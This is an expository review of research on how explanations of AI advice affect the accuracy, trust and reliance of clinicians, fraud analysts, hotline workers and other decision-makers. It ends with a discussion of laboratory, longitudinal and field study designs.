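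The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were expert radiologists and that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations increased the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI, but did not significantly reduce reading time. For someone who is right 80% of the time alone, this increase in odds would raise accuracy to about 88%.

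That gain includes the effect of the advice itself and leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong, so it does not isolate the effect of the annotations. Gaube and colleagues do, however, report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This makes sense if an annotation leads a skeptical reader to look again at a spot they had passed over.

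They also found that rejecting right advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because the AI was right so often. If a reader rejects 10% of the right advice and accepts 30% of the wrong advice, then with 40 right and 10 wrong recommendations, the reader makes four mistakes by rejecting advice and three by accepting it. To decide which habit to correct, a hospital needs the number of mistakes as well as the rates.

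Other clinicians have been similarly reluctant to use AI advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, who judged cases such as knee MRIs and heart traces before seeing AI advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and failing to use it was a bigger problem than misusing it. Warnings about over-reliance, which suit many studies with the public, could lead clinicians who already underuse the advice to make worse decisions.

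Explaining an AI's reading of a medical image does not always help clinicians more than the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had most influenced it. With the map, they made about seven more correct readings out of 875, but they always saw it last, so even that small gain could reflect another look at the image. Such a map also may not outline anything a surgeon would recognize.

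A study can show whether explanations protect people from wrong advice only if some of its advice is wrong. All the advice in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* was right, and the researchers acknowledge that results could differ with wrong advice.

### Surveys in which nobody decides

In a 2026 survey of 275 Spanish health professionals, explainability was much more strongly related to trust ratings (coefficient 0.63) than stated accuracy was (0.10). The researchers did not observe any decisions.

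Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital would be mistaken to choose a well-explained system over a more accurate one, as it might if it relied on those coefficients. Clinicians who saw only predictions were about 14 percentage points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one. Adding explanations changed accuracy by about 2 points or less with either model.

Even the surveys disagree. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trusting a system, though they still wanted explanations. Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. Ranking requires people to judge which factor should matter more, while a coefficient measures how their ratings vary together.

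Favorable ratings are also common in studies of medical images. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more when it explained its classifications. The review of medical imaging describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. These results matter for adoption, but the experiments on antidepressants and sepsis give little reason to expect that clinicians will make better decisions.

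### Factory inspectors and fraud analysts

Image explanations have clearly helped in some expert work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues asked electronics factory workers to inspect products for defects and radiologists to check chest X-rays for lung lesions. Some participants saw only the AI's assessment, and others also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that led to it. The workers made 9,600 assessments and the radiologists 5,650.

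Heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% CI 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). In each study, both groups had the AI's advice, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. These results likely differ from those of the biased-model experiment partly because the AI's advice was easier to check. An inspector can look at a marked solder joint and see whether it is faulty, but a highlighted area in the lung of a patient with respiratory failure may be abnormal under more than one of the three diagnoses.

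Work with fraud analysts has been less encouraging, and its conclusions changed with the study design. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues gave analysts real transactions in three forms: the data alone, the data with a model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation from one of three common methods. Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. All three explanation methods improved accuracy compared with the data and score without an explanation.

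Given that result, a company that already shows its analysts a score would conclude that it should add explanations, while one that shows neither might change nothing if it can accept the extra time. Without the first condition, Jesus and colleagues would have reported only benefits from explanations.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment under conditions closer to how analysts would use the system. They found no evidence that the explanation methods added anything useful. Both teams studied real analysts and real fraud, so recruiting experts was not enough to settle whether the explanations help. The tasks, data and scoring of decisions also have to match the job. In fraud detection, for instance, the score should reflect the money at stake.

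### Novices and experts on the same task

Comparing studies of different professions can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks also differ. This problem affects the skin-condition experiments mentioned earlier, in which fluent explanations swayed people with clinical training less. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public decided whether moles were melanomas, while 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in photographs of many different conditions.

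Members of the public each judged 12 images, and the AI was always right on ten of them. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's advice.

| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
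| With a language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Participants performed best on average with the language-model explanations, but these explanations also reduced performance the most when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other models, the explanations would lead to better performance than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

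Without AI advice, the physicians named the right disease first for 11.5% of the photographs, and the advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient, but their accuracy was already too low to fall much. Each physician saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice and, if those were of average difficulty, would have got only about 0.3 of them right alone, so most would have had no correct diagnosis to abandon. They could also have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, which would not have changed their accuracy.

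The published version, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes experienced physicians as benefiting "irrespective of the AI model's accuracy". The preprint's figures don't fully support this, because these physicians' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI was wrong.

To compare people on the same task, the researchers also gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", which the researchers define as giving right answers only when the AI was right. But someone who ignores the AI will also fit this definition if they can't diagnose the cases the AI gets wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician who never looked at the AI would have roughly a three-in-four chance of being labeled deferential. The label therefore partly reflects skill, so it is unsurprising that deferential participants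 had been less accurate before seeing the advice.

A better comparison would use Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative self-reliance, which leaves out cases that people initially got wrong. The comparison would need easier cases or many more of them, because the physicians' first answers were seldom right.

Zewe reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Their gain was largest in that condition, 8.1 points more than with language-model explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .268). Physicians' confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had language-model explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This could be worth some loss of accuracy, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or call a dermatologist.

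In other studies too, less specialized clinicians often gain more from AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment where annotated advice significantly improved how internal and emergency medicine physicians read chest X-rays, while radiologists improved only slightly. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT*, emergency clinicians with AI found about as many abnormalities on head scans as radiologists did without it.

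Specialists who use AI advice well may still gain little from it if they already get most cases right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes research in which language-model suggestions were most useful in challenging cases, where readers were unsure or struggled to list the possible diagnoses. A study that includes only routine cases could therefore miss a tool's benefit to specialists in difficult ones.

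Expertise is also specific to the task. Primary care physicians are experts compared with the public, but few could identify these diseases from a photograph. Researchers can measure how well each participant does without help, rather than relying on job titles, and check whether that predicts their response to the advice.

### Written cases or real ones

Experts lose some of their advantage in an experiment because researchers withhold information they would normally use. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw a photograph without the patient's age or history, and the intensive-care clinicians could not examine anyone. With that information, they might have caught more of the AI's mistakes. But participants also had no other patients waiting and no legal liability, and busier doctors might check the AI's output less. It is unclear whether written cases make experts look better or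 worse than they are.

The mix of cases in a study also affects how useful AI assistance appears, and this effect is easier to predict. In the head-scan study with emergency clinicians, AI assistance raised the share of critical abnormalities that clinicians found from 82.8% to 89.7%, but lowered the share of scans they correctly cleared from 84.5% to 78.9%. At those rates, if 100 of a hospital's 1,000 scans had a critical abnormality, AI assistance would lead to about seven more detections and 50 more false alarms. If 500 did, it would lead to about 35 more detections and 28 more false alarms, which looks like a much better trade-off. Researchers often include a high proportion of abnormal scans to get enough of them, so anyone applying the results to their own hospital would need to redo this calculation with that hospital's proportion.

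Results can differ on real cases. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head scans at one medical center, in which AI did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or shorten the time to a report. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* adds that the radiologists alone outperformed the AI alone, so they had less to gain from it. These results do not contradict Gaube and colleagues' findings about annotations, because the two studies used different systems and readers.

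Large samples and realistic participants are hard to combine. The review of medical imaging judged only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, to be at low risk of bias. The study it considered most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people, none of them medical experts, to different explanations. Counterfactuals did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Small studies of experts are still valuable if researchers use them for the right purpose. A study of 24 clinicians was too small to estimate how an explanation affected agreement, but it showed that agreement was the wrong thing to measure. Even a study of 457 clinicians, which established an 11-point loss from biased advice, could not settle whether explanations recovered 2 points of that loss. Gaube and colleagues could collect up to 18,750 readings from 125 people by having everyone read every scan under all three conditions.

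A reasonable compromise would be to use complete records of past patients whose diagnosis later became certain. Clinicians could ask for any test result in the record, as they would on the ward, and the study would still include the AI's real mistakes. Researchers could add cases of the faults they most want clinicians to catch, then weight the results to match how often those faults occur in practice.

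## Field and long-term studies compared with single sessions

Most of the experiments so far lasted one session, so they show how people respond to explanations that are new to them. In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues pointed out that the trust scales they reviewed treated trust as a fixed state and measured it once, after participants had finished their tasks. They recommended giving participants a few items after individual trials or explanations, and the full scale partway through and again at the end.

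They also described how trust might change. A skeptical user reads a good explanation and comes to trust the system for good reason. The system then makes a mistake that no person would make, and the user stops believing any of its outputs. After more explanations and more experience, the user may learn when to rely on it. A trust questionnaire would give a different result at each point.

People may also open explanations out of curiosity in the first week and ignore them by the tenth. They may learn where the system fails and no longer need an explanation, or lose the skill to do the work alone. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research by Karapanos and colleagues that divides technology use into orientation, incorporation and identification, as people move from exploring a product to making it part of their lives. A one-hour study covers only the start of orientation.

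### Trust and reliance over repeated advice

Repeated measurement can show how trust changes within a single session. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was either accurate or inaccurate, and the explanations were either human-like or abstract. People trusted the accurate AI more. Their reported trust in it grew over the 20 cases, and their reliance on it did not decline.

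Kahr and colleagues (2024) analyzed this design in more detail and got comparable results in a replication. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate. That is reassuring, but every participant received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show how trust and reliance would have developed without one.

The researchers also found that trust in earlier cases correlated with trust and reliance in later ones. This could be partly because some people are more trusting throughout.

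In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice from an AI that made an error either early or late in the series. Reported trust fell and quickly recovered in both cases, while reliance fell significantly only after early errors. A questionnaire given only at the end could have missed the fall in trust. The researchers suggest that people who have already seen a system do well are more tolerant of an occasional error. Whether that tolerance is justified depends on the error. It could lose a bank money, for example, if the bank's model has started to misjudge a new type of application.

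Kahr's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across the thesis's studies, trust and reliance developed differently over time. Early experiences could also anchor people's behavior, so they temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little after its performance changed.

Some effects may take several sessions to appear. *X-ToM* (2019), which presents a system for explaining image recognition, measured eight people's reliance after every session. Reliance improved significantly after about 2.5 sessions for one of the system's three inference processes and after about 4.5 sessions for the other two. A single-session study would have missed these improvements, although with so few people it is hard to know how much they came from the explanations rather than practice.

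People can use a system for a long time without learning when it is wrong. In four experiments with repeated conversations, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and so could learn very little about the model's mistakes from ten years of refusals. A laboratory study that reveals the right answer after each case may therefore overstate how well people would learn at work.

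### Ways to follow people over time

Researchers who want to study people for weeks or months have several methods, each with its own main weakness.

| Method | Steps | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated short scales | Ask the same few questions at set intervals, and note what the system did in between | Dissatisfied people drop out |
| Usage logs | Record when people open an explanation, how long they keep it open and what they decide next | The same click can mean interest, confusion or habit |
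| Diaries and interviews | Have people describe particular cases soon after they happen, then ask what has changed over the months | People forget, and those who gave up on the system are hard to find |
| Staggered rollout | Introduce explanations at one site at a time, in random order | The model or the workload changes during the rollout |
| Randomized trial in a live system | Randomly choose which workers or cases get explanations | Nobody may ever learn the right answer |

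Dropout can create a trend where none exists. Suppose five doctors rate a tool 5 and five rate it 3, for an average of 4. If three of the less satisfied doctors quit, the average rises to 4.43 although nobody has changed their mind. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a five-day diary study of an AI assistant for physicians, had 27 diary entries on the first day and 20 on the second, and only 10 of its 28 participants completed all five days. Those 10 participants' ratings did not change significantly, but this result does not cover the 18 who missed at least one day. Five days is also a short time for novelty to wear off.

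Logs avoid this problem because people don't have to answer any questions. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found studies that recorded clicks on explanations, whether people opened or skipped them, and how long they spent on them. These measures need careful interpretation. Suppose loan officers open the bar chart for 80% of applications in the first week and 20% in the twelfth. They may have lost interest, or they may have learned which charts are worth reading. Researchers could check which charts the officers still open. If 10 of 100 applications have missing credit records, and the officers open 9 of those charts but only 11 of the other 90, they are using the charts selectively and probably well.

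Time spent on an explanation is just as ambiguous. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to test a prototype that recommends changes to nurses' shifts. With explanations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they needed to judge. Their acceptance of the recommendations and their confidence did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking, though in a log the same behavior would have looked like strong engagement.

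The system can also change during a study. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes the five-month deployment of an AI research assistant that declines to answer when it lacks good sources. It declined 40% to 70% of questions when it had 50 reports to draw on, and fewer than 10% after its developers added about 4,000 more. If users' trust changed between the start and the end, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from growing familiarity and how much from the system answering more questions. Researchers should record every update and, if they can, keep one group on the old version.

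Returning users of AVA reported saving between 2.4 and 3.9 hours a week, more than one-time users did. The researchers suggest that people become more efficient with sustained use, but people who find a tool useful are also more likely to come back to it.

Interviews can show why people behave as they do. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts had come to trust the system while knowing its flaws, but frequent attempts to improve it disrupted their trust because each change made it harder to understand and control. They also overrode correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. Most measures of reliance would count this as under-reliance, even though the experts were pursuing a goal that those measures leave out.

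### Radiologists in three departments

Direct observation takes the most time, but it can reveal habits that logs and interviews miss. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months they observed more than 500 hours of work and 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

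Radiologists in three departments each consulted an AI tool after forming their own opinion. One tool marked possible nodules on lung scans, one marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and one estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. None of the tools gave reasons for its results. In all three departments, the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most cases, which at first made the radiologists less certain.

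Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses. They zoomed in on each marked area, scrolled through the neighboring images, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist had overlooked three areas that the AI marked. After examining them, the radiologist rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. When the tool failed to load, another radiologist called a technician and put the case aside to wait.

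Lebovitz and colleagues report that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection. The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case. After years of checking marks they considered false alarms, they usually glanced at the AI's results and dismissed them.

A usage log would not have shown this difference, because radiologists in all three departments clicked to display the results. A single laboratory session probably would not have shown it either. The breast radiologists had developed their habit over years of heavy workloads, and a newcomer given ten minutes per scan might have examined every mark.

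The study can't establish why the departments differed. Time pressure is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the lung radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly. The departments also had different tools, diseases and images, and a lung scan offers many more views to check than a single X-ray of a hand. The study also can't show whether the lung radiologists' extra effort led to better diagnoses, because the hospital lacked full information about patients' later health. In one breast case, a radiologist was worried by an area the AI had not marked, and further images suggested it was benign. Following the AI might have spared the patient those tests, but nobody could be sure without long-term results.

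The two studies also differ in what they count as an explanation. Gaube and colleagues treated annotations on head scans as explanations, whereas Lebovitz and colleagues treated marks on lung scans as results without explanations. Both kinds of marking show the person reading the scan where to look, and how much they help probably depends on whether that person has the time and the images to check.

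### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Lebovitz and colleagues knew little about which AI results were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave other researchers a rare chance to study known mistakes in real work.

Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20 without explaining the score. The tool labels some high-risk reports "mandatory", meaning a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

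De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analyzed decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the share they investigated among reports that met the tool's criterion for mandatory investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

For part of this time, the fault made the tool display some wrong scores, and the researchers later calculated the correct ones. Workers investigated 66% of all the reports labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose score was too low and about 30% of the others, apparently because they had noticed risks that the score missed.

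No laboratory could reproduce this properly, and deliberately showing workers wrong scores for real children would be unethical. The workers also had advantages that participants in an experiment often lack. They knew what the caller had said, could look up the correct information in county records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later might not do as well, and only a longer study could show whether they do.

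The evidence is weaker because the recalculated scores sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If an investigation led to such a change, a report could have received a higher recalculated score partly because workers had investigated it, which would make the workers look more perceptive than they were. The researchers expect that these changes mattered less than the software fault.

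Among reports that met the mandatory criterion, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the tool displayed. This suggests good judgment, but it leaves unclear how the tool increased that share from 58% to 71%. If the displayed score had caused the increase, the share should have stayed closer to 58% for reports whose risk the fault had hidden. The launch may have led workers to consult the records more carefully, or the risk in those reports may have been unusually easy to recognize.

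It is also unclear how good the decisions were. After the launch, social workers accepted 21% of the investigated families for services, up from 18%, which suggests that hotline workers were choosing better. But nobody visited the families whose reports were screened out, so the researchers could not count the children the hotline missed.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, explanations listing the factors behind each score might have exposed the fault, or they might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records, in which case workers would have missed more errors. Researchers could test this safely by putting the same fault into old reports and randomly choosing which workers see the factors.

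Records of decisions don't show workers' reasons. In a 2022 study, Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers at a child-welfare agency. How much the workers relied on the agency's tool depended on information they had about a case that the model lacked, what they believed the tool could do, and whether they thought the model was predicting something other than what they had to decide. In Allegheny County, for example, the tool predicts whether a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call, but hotline workers also have to consider what the caller has just told them and how many investigations the agency can carry out. Reliance also depended on pressure from the organization, which an experiment without supervisors or agency rules would leave out.

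### How people question language models

Records of ordinary conversations can cover many more people than observation at one workplace. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. A language model classified each of these messages as accepting the answer by moving on, checking it by asking for a source or confirmation, or challenging it by disputing it.

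Users checked or challenged the claim or recommendation in 28.7% of the 368,644 messages that responded to a checkable one. They often had little to inspect. The researchers' software detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% included a web address. A small audit suggested that about a third of these detections were wrong. After correcting for this, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

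Most of the apparent persistence of skepticism from one message to the next came from differences between conversations, some of which had far more questioning than others. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one than if they had accepted it. But when Biswas and Lin compared messages within the same conversation, the difference was −2.9 points overall and 3.9 points in conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges. The correlations between earlier and later trust in the legal experiments could have a similar explanation.

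The collections are less informative about the effects of explanations. The feature closest to an explanation was a visible record of the model's reasoning. This record was associated with relatively more challenging than checking in one collection, and with relatively more checking in the other. The two collections have different users and models, so the study can't show how displaying the reasoning would affect a given user.

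Biswas and Lin also could not see users' private beliefs, their later decisions, or whether they clicked on a source or checked an answer elsewhere. Someone who read the source carefully and then moved on would count as accepting the answer. People who left without replying don't appear at all, whether they were satisfied or had given up. Because the researchers did not judge whether the answers were correct, 28.7% could be too much questioning or far too little.

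### Testing explanations in live work

To learn how explanations affect real work, researchers have to vary them on the job. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several trial designs, three of which would suit the bank from the earlier examples.

In a parallel trial, the bank randomly chooses which loan officers get bar charts and keeps the groups the same for months. This shows how the effect of the charts develops, but detecting a small difference requires many officers.

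In an interleaved trial, the software randomly decides for each application whether to offer a chart. This design needs fewer officers, but what they learn from a chart carries over to later applications. An officer who learns from one chart that the model treats missing records as zero years of credit can catch the same fault later without a chart. The trial could then find no benefit from the chart, even though it taught the officer something lasting.

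A stepped-wedge trial staggers a rollout in random order. For example, four branches might start without charts, with one more branch receiving them each month. If the developers update the model in the third month, when two branches have charts, all four get the update, so researchers can still compare branches with and without charts that month. By the fifth month, some officers will have used charts for much longer than others. An average across branches would hide an effect that fades or grows, so researchers should estimate the effect separately for each length of use.

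In any of these trials, researchers should compare applications by whether officers could open a chart, not by whether they did. Suppose officers are right 75% of the time without charts and 76% when charts are available, and that they open 20% of the available charts. They are right on 64% of the applications where they open the chart and 79% of the others. The charts seem harmful, but the officers may simply be opening them for harder applications. If a chart affects a decision only when an officer opens it,

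effect per opened chart = effect of offering charts / share opened = 1 / 0.20 = 5 percentage points.

Officers would therefore have been right on only 59% of those harder applications without the charts. This calculation also fails if what officers learn from a chart affects their decisions on other applications.

Very few published deployments from 2025 or 2026 vary the explanation while people do real work. The nurse-scheduling study compared recommendations with and without explanations, but it used a prototype. One reason is that such studies take a lot of time and effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the developers of a medical AI system for 18 months. At the end, three clinicians tested the system with nine infants, and even that required permission from the head of the clinic because the system was not yet an approved medical device.

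Almost all the evidence about the effects of explanations comes from short experiments, while the most detailed field studies, at the hospital and the hotline, looked at tools that gave no explanations. Laboratory experiments are better at showing whether one explanation leads to better decisions than another, because researchers can control the advice and know the right answers. But they are weaker evidence of what busy people will do after a year of using a tool. Field studies can show that people have stopped checking the advice or are under pressure to follow it, but they can rarely show whether an explanation is the cause.

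A study could combine the strengths of both. The bank could run a parallel trial for a year and give all the officers the same kind of laboratory test every three months, using old applications with known outcomes and planted faults in some of the model's recommendations. The test would show whether officers with charts catch more faults, and the logs would show whether they still open the charts in their daily work.

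Part of each test should take place without AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) observes that even studies of repeated use have focused on whether people rely on an AI appropriately rather than on whether they can still reason without it. The paper cites research by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use AI feedback. If the officers' accuracy with AI stayed at 78% all year while their accuracy without it fell from 70% to 62%, the bank's ordinary records would not show the decline until the model failed.
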